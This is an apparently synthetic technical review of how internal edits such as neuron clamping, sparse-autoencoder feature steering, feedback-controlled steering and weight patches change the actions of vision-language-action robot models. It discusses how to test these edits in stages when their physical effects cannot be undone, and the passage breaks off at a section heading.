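# Testing internal model interventions when their effects are physical and cannot be undone

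## Internal edits, robot models and effects that cannot be undone

An internal edit is a deliberate change to the numbers inside a neural network, made to change what the network does. Researchers developed these edits mainly on language models, to change the tone or content of text. They now also apply them to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. An edit to a VLA changes how a robot moves around objects and people. Removing the edit restores the model but does not undo any physical harm the robot has already caused.

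In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated robot arm that had to put a yellow and white mug in a microwave and close the door. The task came from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. Without any edit, the model carried the mug too low and failed to place it. The researchers then held a few internal units linked to motion at a fixed high value so that the arm would carry things higher, but it rose too far and struck the top of the microwave. When a feedback controller reduced the edit as the mug went in, the arm finished the task. The collision is a single illustration, and the researchers give no count of how often it happened. The simulator could start the next attempt with an intact mug, but a collision in a real kitchen could break the mug permanently.

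### How the model turns images into movement

A VLA receives one or more camera pictures together with the instruction and, in many designs, the current angles of the robot's joints. An encoder divides each picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers of the same kind that the model uses for words, so that pictures and words form one sequence. The sequence passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The last part of the model converts the activations into commands for how far to move, how to turn the wrist and whether to close the gripper. The robot moves, the scene changes, and the cameras take new pictures to start the next cycle.

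Two designs are common, and they differ in that last part. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a single network that outputs movements the way a language model outputs words. It divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins and gives each bin one of the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. If a dimension covered 10 cm, one bin would be about 0.4 mm wide. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that the network is slow because it produces the seven dimensions of a movement (position, orientation and gripper) one after another. They measured about three cycles a second.

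The other design joins a language-vision network to a smaller "action expert". In the model that Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, introduced, the first network has 3 billion parameters and the expert 300 million. The expert starts from random numbers, $A^0$, and refines them in ten small steps into a batch of 50 movements:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \delta = 0.1$$

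Here $o$ stands for what the model observes, and $v$ is the correction the network has learned to make at each step. The large network processes the images once, and all ten steps reuse the result. According to *ActionCache* (2026), many recent VLAs generate movements this way. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which scales a VLA to 552 billion parameters, uses the same method with four steps instead of ten.

The effect of an edit depends on the model's design. In a single-network model, an edit directly changes the probability of each action token. In a model that joins a language-vision network to an action expert, an edit to the language-vision network affects the motors only through what the action expert takes from it. Because one pass serves a whole batch of movements, the edit affects every movement in that batch.

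A model runs in closed loop when its outputs affect what it sees next, and in open loop when they do not. A working robot does some of both. From batch to batch it runs in closed loop, but within a batch it carries out commands without looking again. On the slower arms that Black and colleagues used, the model took a new look every 0.8 seconds, after 16 movements; on the faster ones it took one every 0.5 seconds, after 25. An arm travelling at 20 cm a second covers 16 cm in 0.8 seconds. Switching off an edit in the middle of a batch therefore changes nothing until the next one, unless the software also throws away the commands still waiting. (Babu and colleagues also apply "open loop" to steering whose strength stays the same whatever happens in the scene. "Fixed steering" is a clearer name for that.)

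### Three kinds of edit

Steering changes activations while the model runs. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes overriding chosen neurons with a fixed value, in simulation and on a physical UR5 arm. Feature clamping uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the activations into many features, with few active at once. The researcher then holds one feature, such as "move up", at a fixed value whatever the cameras show. A model patch changes the weights themselves and lasts until someone loads the old ones. One such method is retraining a few selected attention heads, which *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) lists among related work.

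As software, all three are easy to reverse, provided someone has kept a copy of the old weights.

### What it costs to put things back

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) defines a state as irreversible only if no sequence of allowed actions leads from it back to the starting conditions. Its simulated cases include an object that falls off the table, a joint that burns out from overload, loose grains that scatter, and a box that the robot tapes shut before filling it.

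The definition is exact, but it depends on what the robot itself can reach and do. In one experiment, the researchers trained a simulated arm to move an object to goals near a table's edge, without anyone resetting the scene. With the goals closest to the edge, 95% of test runs ended with the object permanently out of reach. The researchers then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended with the object permanently out of reach.

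An effect is irreversible here if nobody can undo it with an acceptable amount of time, effort or money. For testing an edit, this definition is more useful than asking whether the robot itself can undo the effect, since an arm bolted to a bench may be unable to retrieve an object from the floor that a person could pick up in five seconds. The scale below grades effects by what it would take to undo them.

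| Level | Example | What it takes to restore the earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reset by hand | A cup rolls off the table and survives | A person puts it back, in seconds or minutes |
| 2. Broken object | A mug shatters, or a reagent spills | A replacement and a clean-up; a unique sample has no replacement |
| 3. Damaged robot | A joint burns out, or a gripper bends | Repair, recalibration and a repeat of earlier tests |
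| 4. Injury | The arm crushes a hand | Treatment, which may never restore it fully |

Errors that a robot corrects without help fall below level 1. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected failures from simulated runs and sorted them by what recovery required: repeating a missed grasp, adapting to an object that had shifted slightly, restoring a displaced object first, or clearing an obstruction elsewhere in the scene. On one group of tasks, the $\pi_0$ model recovered from 50.6% of the easiest kind of failure and 2.7% of the hardest. On another group, none of the six models tested recovered from any failure of the hardest kind. Many errors that a robot could correct in principle will therefore need a person in practice, which puts them at level 1.

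The ranking is rough, since a laboratory might well sacrifice a gripper to save an irreplaceable tissue sample. The level depends on the scene as much as on the movement. A downward push that is harmless over foam is a level 4 event over someone's fingers.

The record of injuries comes from ordinary industrial machinery and long predates VLAs. OSHA's *Robotics*, a page from the US workplace safety regulator, describes a worker who entered a robot's working range to do maintenance. The back of the robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole. A test that tracked only the gripper and the object in it would have missed that hazard.

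### Why a motor error needs different tests from a chatbot error

When an edited chatbot produces a bad answer, a filter can usually block it or a reader can ignore it before it causes harm. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that no content filter can correct a misapplied surgical tool afterwards. A robot that carries out 20 to 50 commands a second is also too fast for a person to approve each one. Chatbots that run programs or move money lose some of this protection too, so the important distinction is between outputs that someone reads and outputs that are carried out directly.

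The timing of an edit also matters because, as Buurmeijer and colleagues note, later interventions cannot undo a choice the robot has already made. In one of their hardware tasks, an arm had to pick a banana rather than a metal fork to put in a blender. An edit meant to influence that choice has to work before the gripper closes. If it reaches the right internal value a second later, it has failed, even if the average over the whole run looks good.

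Errors also compound. A small error moves the arm or an object, so the next picture shows a scene slightly unlike those in the training data, and the next batch of movements is likely to be worse. Averaged over the six models that Liu and colleagues tested, success on one group of tasks was 35.5% before a failure and 4.0% after it. They also found that recovery became rarer as batches grew from 4 movements to 32, because the robot made more movements before taking its next picture. Testers can learn a great deal about an edited chatbot by grading its answers to a thousand separate prompts, but testing an edited robot model on a thousand separate camera images would not show how its errors compound.

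Then there is the matter of the first failure. Suppose that each decision carries the same small risk $\varepsilon$ of an irreversible effect. The chance of getting through $t$ decisions without one is

$$P(\text{no irreversible effect}) = (1-\varepsilon)^t$$

and, as Shaik and Venkataraman point out, this shrinks towards zero however small the risk, so long as the robot keeps working and nobody resets the scene. Take a risk of 1 in 10,000 and two decisions a second. A one-minute demonstration goes well about 99 times in 100. An hour of work goes well about 49 times in 100.

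Real risk is less evenly spread than this. Liu and colleagues suggest that failures cluster around grasping, placing and contact with objects, so an hour of moving through empty air is weak evidence about the risk in a minute of handling glass. Resets help only with effects they can reverse. Tidying the table after every attempt keeps level 1 effects from accumulating but does nothing about level 4 effects. An average success rate counts a dropped cup and a crushed hand as one failure each. Measuring the rate of crushed hands directly would mean letting those injuries happen, so tests have to find evidence about such events before the first one occurs.

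### The order of stages

The usual answer is to expose things to the edited model a little at a time, cheapest first.

1. Offline analysis. The edited model processes recorded images and nobody carries out its outputs. Nothing physical is at risk.
2. Simulation. The model runs in closed loop, but the objects it can break exist only in software.
3. Shadow mode. The edited model receives live images while another controller, or a person, drives the robot. The edit adds no physical risk, though whatever is driving still carries its own.
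4. Constrained workspace. The edited model moves a real robot in a small area, under supervision. The robot and everything within its reach are exposed, including anyone who leans in. Testers can lower the stakes with stand-ins: *HazardArena* (2026) used a soft mannequin for a baby and a power strip disconnected from the mains, with a supervisor beside the emergency stop.
5. Operation behind hardware interlocks. An interlock is a device outside the model that prevents or stops motion when a condition is broken. Interlocks should already work at stage 4. Here they become the main protection, because the robot now handles ordinary objects near people, who are exposed to whatever the interlocks fail to sense.
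6. Wider use. Bystanders and property are exposed, perhaps to many robots that share the same edit and therefore the same fault.

This order resembles general advice on learned controllers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, recommends offline evaluation, simulator stress tests, replay in a digital copy of the system and shadow mode, followed by limited release and then full release once engineers have tested monitoring and rollback. It takes the shadow-mode step from the control of communication networks, where rolling back a controller may well restore service. Rolling back an edit to a robot's model restores the model but does not undo what the robot has already done.

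A brief search of preprints from October 2025 onwards found no published protocol that takes an internal edit through all these stages. Hochedel and Lalonde came closest, but they tested whole models rather than edits, using a UR5e arm. They first compared the model's predictions with recorded movements, then tried the unadapted model on the real arm. After retraining it on their own data, they ran offline checks, open-loop and closed-loop simulations, and trials on the real arm with recorded and then live images. They did not include a shadow mode, in which another controller moves the arm.

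Results looked promising offline, but the real arm behaved unstably when it ran in closed loop. Hochedel and Lalonde attribute much of this to problems outside the model, such as mismatched coordinate frames, badly timed data and images prepared differently for training and use. Such problems also make edits harder to test, since a robot that misbehaves after an edit may be doing so because of the edit or because of a camera delay that was there all along. Testers can tell which by running the unedited model through the same stages on the same hardware.

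## How activation edits, feature clamping and model patches change a robot's actions

Each layer of a VLA reads a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, then computes an update and adds it to the list. The formulas below write this list as a vector $h$. Steering changes $h$ partway through the network, and the remaining layers turn the change into different movements. Steering methods differ in how they choose the direction and size of the change, and in whether it depends on what the robot is doing. A model patch instead rewrites the weights that compute the updates, so it needs no extra code while the robot runs.

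### Clamping neurons chosen by the words they promote

Part of each layer is a feed-forward block, whose output Häon and colleagues write as a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The activation $f_i(x)$ of neuron $i$ depends on the input, but its "value vector" $w_i$ does not. A value vector has the same form as the model's final internal state, so researchers can run it through the model's last step, which converts that state into probabilities over words. The most probable words suggest what the neuron stands for. For example, one neuron in $\pi_0$ promotes "tough", "strength" and "toughest". Such patterns were about as common after robot training as before it, even though the trained model outputs only movements.

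To make a UR5 arm carry a toy lower, the researchers searched each neuron's ten most promoted words for "low" and kept the six neurons where it appeared most often. For slower movement they searched for "slow" and "safe". They then overrode the chosen set $S$ with a constant:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \in S \\ f_i(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Subtracting the original output from the edited one gives the change that the clamp makes:

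$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, w_i$$

The effect of clamping a neuron to a constant α therefore depends on what its activation would have been. On the arm, α was 10, so a neuron that would have been at 2 contributes 8 extra units of its value vector, one that would have been at 9 contributes 1 extra unit, and one that would have been at 12 contributes 2 fewer. The clamp also discards any information about the scene that the neuron's own activation carried.

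The method needs access to the network's internals but no new data for choosing the neurons, which is a real advantage in robotics, where data is expensive. (The UR5 needed some data anyway. The model could not do the tasks on that arm until the team had retrained it on 75 demonstrations of one task and 120 of the other.)

The words a neuron promotes are only indirect evidence of how it affects movement. Two of the six "low" neurons also promote "high", and another promotes the first names Darío and Valentín. Häon and colleagues warn that a "slow" group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's effect can change between models and tasks. A list of neurons that worked on one version of a model may therefore not work on the next.

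Babu and colleagues made the search broader and partly automatic. For each of six direction words, such as "up" and "backward", they took the five neurons whose promoted words were closest to it in meaning. They then went through these by hand, removed neurons with unrelated or conflicting words, and kept ten.

### Adding a feature or holding it at a value

Feature clamping uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns directions from the model's own activity. Its encoder computes the feature activations $z$ from $h$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ by multiplying each feature's fixed direction by its activation and adding the results. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$. They allowed 100 of 2,048 features to be active at once in the language-vision network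 and 64 of 1,024 in the action expert.

The simplest edit adds a multiple of one feature's direction $d$ to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

This raises the feature by roughly the same amount wherever it started. Holding the feature at a chosen value $v$ requires a push that depends on its current activation $z$:

$$h' = h + (v - z)\, d$$

Suppose a "move up" feature stands at 0.5 in one scene and 3 in another. Adding 2 takes it to about 2.5 and 5. Holding it at 2 raises it in the first scene and lowers it in the second. (The second formula is for an SAE that does not rescale its inputs. Swann and colleagues' SAE does, so the push needs the same rescaling.)

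There is another way to hold a feature, which is to change $z$ itself and give the network the decoder's output. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, do this in a small navigation network for quadrotor drones. They replace each selected feature $\ell$ with

$$\ell' = m\ell + c$$

Setting $m = 0$ and $c = v$ holds the feature at $v$. Setting $m = 1$ and $c = 0$ leaves the feature unchanged, but the network still receives the SAE's imperfect reconstruction instead of the original activations. Tests of this kind of edit therefore need two controls, one with $m = 1$ and $c = 0$ and one with the original activations.

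The choice of feature matters as much as the formula. Swann and colleagues found that the large majority of features matched memorised sequences from particular training demonstrations. A general feature switches on in many different episodes, in bursts tied to an event such as a grasp. To distinguish the two kinds, they use recorded data to count the share of episodes in which a feature fires and how often it switches on within each, then sort features with a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. Some features fall in between, such as one that fires most strongly when the arm grasps chess pieces in a particular office and more weakly at chess boards elsewhere. Activating a memorised feature can make the arm repeat movements from that feature's training scene, which may not suit the objects now in front of it.

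*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes edits at different points in the network that send an arm towards one object when the instruction names another. Editing the object's name in an early layer changes what the robot looks for. Editing the image patches in a middle layer changes where it perceives each object. A late edit at the token from which the model reads out its action changes the position the robot aims for.

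The researchers also replaced single features with blocks of three, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tends to split a continuous quantity such as position across several features. Redirecting the arm through the object's name took 2.2 blocks on average, compared with 3.5 SAE features. Redirecting it through the image patches took about 20 blocks, compared with 36 features, but in this case the SAE edits carried over better to new scenes. An edit that uses fewer features is easier to inspect but not necessarily more reliable.

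### The smallest shift that brings a prediction inside its limits

None of these formulas contains a target in physical units. Buurmeijer and colleagues supply one by first training an "observer", a linear formula that predicts some quantity of interest from the activations. They average the activations over all tokens at a layer to get a vector $x$, then fit $W$ and $b$ so that

$$\hat\xi = W^\top x + b$$

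comes close to the measured quantity, such as how high the arm lifts an object. This takes labelled data. For their tests in closed loop they reused 50 rollouts of the unedited model.

The edit is the shortest vector $u$ that moves the prediction inside the limits $\xi_{\min}$ and $\xi_{\max}$:

$$u = \begin{cases} (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\dfrac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2} & \text{if } \hat\xi > \xi_{\max} \\[2ex] (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\dfrac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2} & \text{if } \hat\xi < \xi_{\min} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

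Take a toy model with only two activations, $x = (0.02, 0.06)$, and an observer with $W = (3, 4)$ and $b = 0$. The predicted lift is $3 \times 0.02 + 4 \times 0.06 = 0.30$ m, and the limit is 0.10 m. The prediction has to fall by 0.20, and $\lVert W\rVert^2 = 9 + 16 = 25$, so

$$u = -0.20 \times \frac{(3, 4)}{25} = (-0.024, -0.032)$$

The new activations are $(-0.004, 0.028)$, and the observer now predicts $-0.012 + 0.112 = 0.10$ m, exactly at the limit. The shift has length 0.04, whereas changing only the second activation would have needed a shift of 0.05. In the real network, the software adds $u$ to every token, which is the smallest change to the full set of activations that moves their average by $u$.

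Because the shift adapts to the prediction, it avoids two problems with a fixed shift. In a scene with a predicted lift of 0.45 m, the fixed vector $(-0.024, -0.032)$ would leave the prediction at 0.25 m, still far above the limit. If the predicted lift were 0.08 m, the same vector would disturb a movement that needed no correction. The adaptive rule adds only about 1% to the time the model takes to compute its movements.

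The guarantee covers the observer's output, not the robot's motion. The formula makes the predicted lift equal 0.10 m, but the actual lift also depends on how accurate the observer is, whether later layers use the direction $W$ as the observer does, and how closely the arm follows its commands. If the observer is off by 4 cm, the actual lift could be 0.14 m even when everything else works. In one hardware task, the edit was meant to make an arm take a coffee mug by its handle, but the arm still took it by the rim in 26% of runs, although the rule puts the observer's output within bounds each time. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee safety and suggest combining it with filters that act on the movements themselves.

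### Strength set by feedback

A controller can instead measure what the robot is doing and adjust the edit to suit. CTRL-STEER, the method of Babu and colleagues, starts from the difference between a target value $c^*$ and the current value $c^t$, for example of the gripper's height. Call this error $e^t = c^* - c^t$. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, standard in industrial control, then sets the strength:

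$$\alpha^t = K_P\, e^t + K_I\, E^t + K_D\, \delta^t$$

The first term responds to the present error. The second responds to errors that persist, because $E^t$ adds up every error since the start of the run. The third responds to $\delta^t$, the change in the error since the previous step. The gains were $K_P = 4$, $K_I = 0.5$ and $K_D = 1$, and the software kept α between 0 and 20. For height, the target was twice the starting height. If the gripper starts at 0.5 m and passes through 0.6 m and 0.7 m, the errors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the strength at the third step is

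$$\alpha = 4 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1.2 + 1 \times (-0.1) = 1.7$$

The second term could keep growing, a problem engineers call windup, because the error may never disappear. The unedited arm never reached the target height in any of the simulated tasks. If the error stayed at 0.3 m, the sum would push α to its cap after about 120 more steps of a 900-step run. CTRL-STEER's settings include a control horizon of 20 steps, which would prevent windup if it restricts the sum to recent errors, but the formula sums from the start of the run. The cap offers little protection, since a constant α of 20 for height cut average success in simulation from 71% to 27%.

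When α replaces a neuron's activation, as in the clamping formula, setting α to its lower limit of 0 silences the neuron instead of leaving it unchanged. To restore the original model, the software has to remove the override.

The PID rule contains no information about the task. It pushes the arm upwards whenever the arm is below the target, including inside a microwave. The mug that went in safely in the earlier illustration did so under CTRL-STEER's second controller, a small network trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. The reward at each step was

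$$r_t = r_{\text{steer}}(t) + \lambda\, r_{\text{task}}$$

where the first part grows with height or speed and the second pays for completing the task. The controller's inputs are the activations of the ten chosen neurons, their latest changes, the strengths it last applied and the fraction of the run that has passed. It receives neither the camera image nor the distance to the microwave's roof, so any caution near the roof has to come from patterns in those neurons and from timing.

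This reward has no penalty for a collision that does not stop the task, so a run in which the mug scrapes the roof and still ends up inside earns the full task reward. Das and colleagues handle this better in their drone controller, which also learns its edits by reinforcement learning. Their reward subtracts a weighted score for crashes and contacts, and the controller can produce only edits within fixed bounds.

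Both learned controllers need many attempts to learn from, including failures, so in practice they are trained in a simulator. Babu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task. Such a controller is a second learned system on top of the model being edited, and a test of the edit has to cover both.

### Steering only when a run resembles past failures

*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) intervenes only when the current run begins to look like one that failed. It uses an SAE feature and the additive formula $h' = h + \alpha d$, but sets α from the feature's recent history. The method requires 24 labelled rollouts per task, including at least two successes and two failures.

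The software uses the shape of the feature's activation history. It takes the activation at three moments and records only the order of the three values, so 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 becomes "lowest, highest, middle". It counts how often each of the six possible orders occurs, once for consecutive moments and once for moments two steps apart, and adds a few summary statistics. The resulting 18 numbers describe how the feature has been rising and falling, and make it possible to compare fast and slow runs without lining them up in time.

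Before deployment, the software computes this description for every feature in every labelled run. It then picks the feature whose descriptions differ most between successes and failures, allowing for how much they vary within each group. During a new run, two gates have to open before any edit takes place:

1. The support gate opens when the history is long enough, and close enough to the stored runs, for a comparison to mean something. The software draws 500 plausible versions of the current description and requires at least 65% of them to have enough stored neighbours nearby.
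2. The failure gate opens when the current description is closer to the stored failures than to the stored successes.

Each gate opens only after several passing checks in a row and closes only after several failing ones, which prevents rapid switching. When both gates are open, the software tries values of α from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.5, estimates the feature's resulting activation for each, and keeps the value whose description is closest to the successes. If either gate is closed, α is 0 and the model runs unedited.

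The gates appear to make steering more effective. On one simulated benchmark, mean success was 36% with both gates, 22% with steering but neither gate, and 24% without steering. The search for α predicts the feature's activity, not the arm's movement, so a good score is no evidence that the next movement is safe. The support gate also needs some history, so no correction is possible at the very start of a run.

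The method has a larger problem when effects are irreversible, because its stored runs are labelled only as success or failure at the task. A run in which the robot knocked over a glass and then finished the task counts as a success, so the method would steer towards it. The method also has no record of any kind of failure that never occurred in the 24 runs. Reviewing the labelled runs for damage before storing them would fix the misleading success labels but would not supply the missing kinds of failure.

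### Pulling activations towards those of successful runs

Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering, or COAST, also learns from successes and failures, but applies the same edit throughout. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, collect 15 rollouts per task and record activations at one layer, in the action expert for models that have one. From the successes they compute a covariance matrix $R$, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction, and turn it into a filter called a conceptor:

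$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

The constant $a$ sets how selective the filter is. A direction with variance $\lambda$ keeps a fraction $\lambda / (\lambda + a^{-2})$ of its size. With $a = 1$, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% and one with variance 0.1 keeps about 9%. A second conceptor comes from the failures. COAST combines the two into a filter that favours directions prominent in successes but not in failures:

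$$C_{\text{steer}} = \big(C_{\text{success}}^{-1} + (I - C_{\text{failure}})^{-1} - I\big)^{-1}$$

The edit blends this filter with the unedited activations, with a strength β between 0 and 1:

$$h' = M h, \qquad M = (1-\beta)\, I + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}}$$

If the success filter keeps a direction at 0.9 and the failure filter keeps it at 0.2, the combined value is $(1/0.9 + 1/0.8 - 1)^{-1} \approx 0.73$. If both filters keep a direction at 0.9, the combined value is about 0.10. With β = 0.3, the edit multiplies the first direction by 0.92 and the second by 0.73. COAST therefore moves activations towards the pattern of successful runs without amplifying any direction. It shrinks directions specific to success less than all others, including those that successes and failures share.

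The filter does this on every input, including in runs that were going well, so the choice of β matters. Miao and colleagues note that the full filter can be too aggressive. One variant fits a separate filter for each step in which an action expert refines its movements. Another fits the filter without failure data, for tasks that have none.

Researchers disagree about how well the method generalizes. Miao and colleagues report large gains in simulation and on a real robot arm. Zhou and colleagues tested what they call the successes-only variant and found that it performed about as well as the unedited model in most simulated settings and worse on real hardware. Their description of that variant also mentions failed runs, so it is unclear which version they tested.

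### Model patches

Steering that adds a fixed $\alpha d$ to the residual stream at some layer gives exactly the same output as a patch that adds $\alpha d$ to the constant term of the update just before it. The arm would move the same way, and the two edits would differ only in where the change is stored and how someone removes it. Edits that depend on the run, such as SteerAct's, have no such simple equivalent.

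A targeted weight edit changes one weight matrix so that a chosen input produces a chosen output. If a layer computes $Ak$ for an input $k$ and the editor wants $v^*$ instead, the smallest change to the matrix that achieves this is

$$A' = A + \frac{(v^* - Ak)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

A rank-one weight edit changes a layer's output for a chosen input $k$, and methods for changing single facts in language models build on this idea. Any other input $x$ receives the same correction multiplied by $(k^\top x)/(k^\top k)$, which measures its overlap with $k$, so an input with no overlap is unaffected. Successive camera views of the same kitchen are likely to overlap a good deal, so an edit meant for the moment a robot grasps an object could also act while its arm approaches.

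In a small fine-tune, training determines how the weights change. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original matrix and learns a correction $BA_r$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 32,768 numbers to learn instead of about a million. Such a small correction can still have a large effect on behaviour. When Miao and colleagues fine-tuned models this way on the same 15 rollouts that COAST used, average success fell in five of the six combinations of model and simulated benchmark. They attribute this to overfitting to so few examples.

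Researchers can change a robot's actions by using a feature to choose which training examples its model learns from. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes a feature that activates when a robot arm recovers from a missed grasp. The researchers used it to find recovery episodes in DROID, a large collection of demonstrations on real arms. They then fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on DROID but excluded those moments, 1.38% of the training tokens, from the learning signal.

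The researchers closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The paper's text reports an increase from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials, while its results table reports 3.13 to 12.93 seconds over 15. In both cases the robot took at least four times as long, and it still completed ordinary tasks. The patch would be undesirable on a working robot because it suppresses a useful behaviour, but it shows that a small change to the training data can remove a recovery skill without lowering the success rate on undisturbed tasks, which most testers would check first.

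Merging combines the weights of two trained models, usually an original and a fine-tuned version of it:

$$\theta' = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\lambda = 0$ gives the old model and $\lambda = 1$ the new one. The aim is to keep a new skill without losing old ones, but half the change in weights need not produce half the change in behaviour. For example, a two-layer network that computes $y = pqx$ returns $x$ both when $p = q = 1$ and when $p = q = -1$, but averaging those weights gives $p = q = 0$, so the merged network always returns zero. Models fine-tuned from the same original usually stay much closer together than this, but a merged model is still a new model, and test results for the two models it combines do not carry over to it.

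### Removing an edit and recording what it did

The table compares the methods as someone would meet them while running a robot.

| Method | How to remove it | Does it act on every input? | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped neurons | Remove the override; α = 0 silences the neurons | Yes | The activations that the clamp replaced |
| Added feature | Set α to 0 | Yes | The feature's activation before and after |
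| Held feature | Remove the override | Yes, unless the feature is already at the chosen value | The feature's activation before and after |
| Smallest shift | Stop adding $u$ | Only when the prediction is outside its limits | The prediction, $u$ and the measured motion |
| Feedback | Remove the override and clear the stored errors | Yes, with varying strength | The error, α and time spent at the cap |
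| SteerAct | Force α to 0 | Only when both gates are open | Both gates, α and the distances to stored runs |
| COAST | Set β to 0 | Yes | The filter, β and the size of the change to $h$ |
| Model patch | Restore the old weights | Yes, though the effect varies with the input | The version of the weights and the data behind them |

Any of the steering methods can be turned off the next time the model runs, though the robot may still carry out movements already waiting in the current batch. Undoing a patch usually takes longer because the original weights have to be reloaded. A model with 3.3 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 6.6 GB, which takes more than three seconds to load at 2 GB a second. Keeping both versions in memory makes the switch almost immediate but doubles the memory needed. A LoRA correction kept separate from the original matrix needs no reload, because the software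 can stop adding it.

When an edit ends halfway through a task, the unedited model has to continue from wherever the edit left the robot, which may be a position it would never have reached by itself. For example, an arm steered to carry a mug unusually high is still holding it there when the edit ends. Removing an edit mid-run therefore needs its own tests, and it is often safer to stop the arm before removing the edit.

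A steered model needs testing as much as a patched one does, because its movements come from a computation that tests of the original model didn't cover. Das and colleagues say steering avoids the need to validate the model again, as fine-tuning would require, but this is true only when steering is switched off and the robot is running the original model, for which the earlier test results still apply.

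Logs are also easier to interpret for steering than for a patch. Software can record the activations before and after the edit at each step, so an investigator can see whether the edit was active when something broke. A patch leaves no such record, so the investigator has to run the old weights on the recorded inputs to see what would have been different. Even for steering, the record has to come from inside the model. Miao and colleagues warn that a steered robot is hard to tell from an unmodified one by its movements alone, and that the same method could steer a robot towards failure. They recommend logging every filter in use as part of the robot's specification and monitoring its outputs separately.

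## What offline analysis shows about an edit, and where steering proves unreliable

Offline analysis requires only recorded inputs and computing time, so a tester can compare the edited and unedited models on thousands of inputs at dozens of steering strengths. The danger is that an edit can pass this comparison and still cause unwanted behavior. Research on language models has found several ways this can happen, and there are others specific to robot models.

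### Effects that differ from input to input

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs instead. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one trait, such as sycophancy. Every question had two answers, and only one displayed the trait. For each training question $i$, they recorded the activations for the answer with the trait, $a_i^+$, and for the other answer, $a_i^-$. The steering vector is the average difference:

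$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

They then added $\lambda v$ to the activations on new questions from the same set, with seven values of $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5. At each value they measured $m$, the model's raw score for the answer with the trait minus its score for the other answer. The "steerability" of a question is the slope of the best straight line through the seven points. Because the values of $\lambda$ are symmetric around zero, the slope is

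$$s = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j m_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The slope is positive if steering works as intended on that question and negative if it pushes the model the opposite way. Tan and colleagues call inputs with negative slopes anti-steerable. Slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

Both tested models are now several generations old, but an average can hide the same problem in any model. Suppose an edit is meant to make a robot arm carry objects higher. In 70 of 100 recorded scenes, the edit raises the predicted lift by 5 cm, and in the other 30 it lowers the lift by 3 cm. The average gain of 2.6 cm looks like a modest success, but in 30 scenes the arm would carry its load closer to whatever is underneath.

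Some of the variation had nothing to do with the trait. The researchers had balanced the training questions so that the answer with the trait was A as often as B, but some vectors still worked better when that answer was A and others when it was B. In some sets, this bias explained much of the variation. A robot edit built from equal numbers of left-hand and right-hand grasps could have the same fault, so a tester should report results for each hand separately.

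### What predicts an unreliable edit

Braun (2025) offers a later explanation in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis that covers 36 of these question sets. Braun found two measurements that predict how reliably a vector steers, and both use only the activations used to build it.

Two offline measurements can help indicate where steering will be unreliable. One is how closely the training differences agree in direction. For example, the differences $(3, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$ average to the steering vector $(1, 0.5)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the first difference and −0.32 with the second. Because the vector points partly against the second difference, it could well backfire on inputs like the example that produced that difference. The other measurement is how cleanly the examples with and without the trait separate when projected onto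 the steering direction. If the two groups overlap heavily, moving along that direction does not reliably turn one into the other.

Braun's explanation for unreliable steering is that a single straight direction is often too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour. Better training prompts may not help much, because seven ways of writing the prompts produced steering vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

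For a robot edit, both measurements would take minutes on labelled frames, so they are a quick way to rule out an edit. They give only weak grounds for accepting one, because the evidence behind them consists of correlations across question sets in one language model.

### Passing the usual checks and failing on changed inputs

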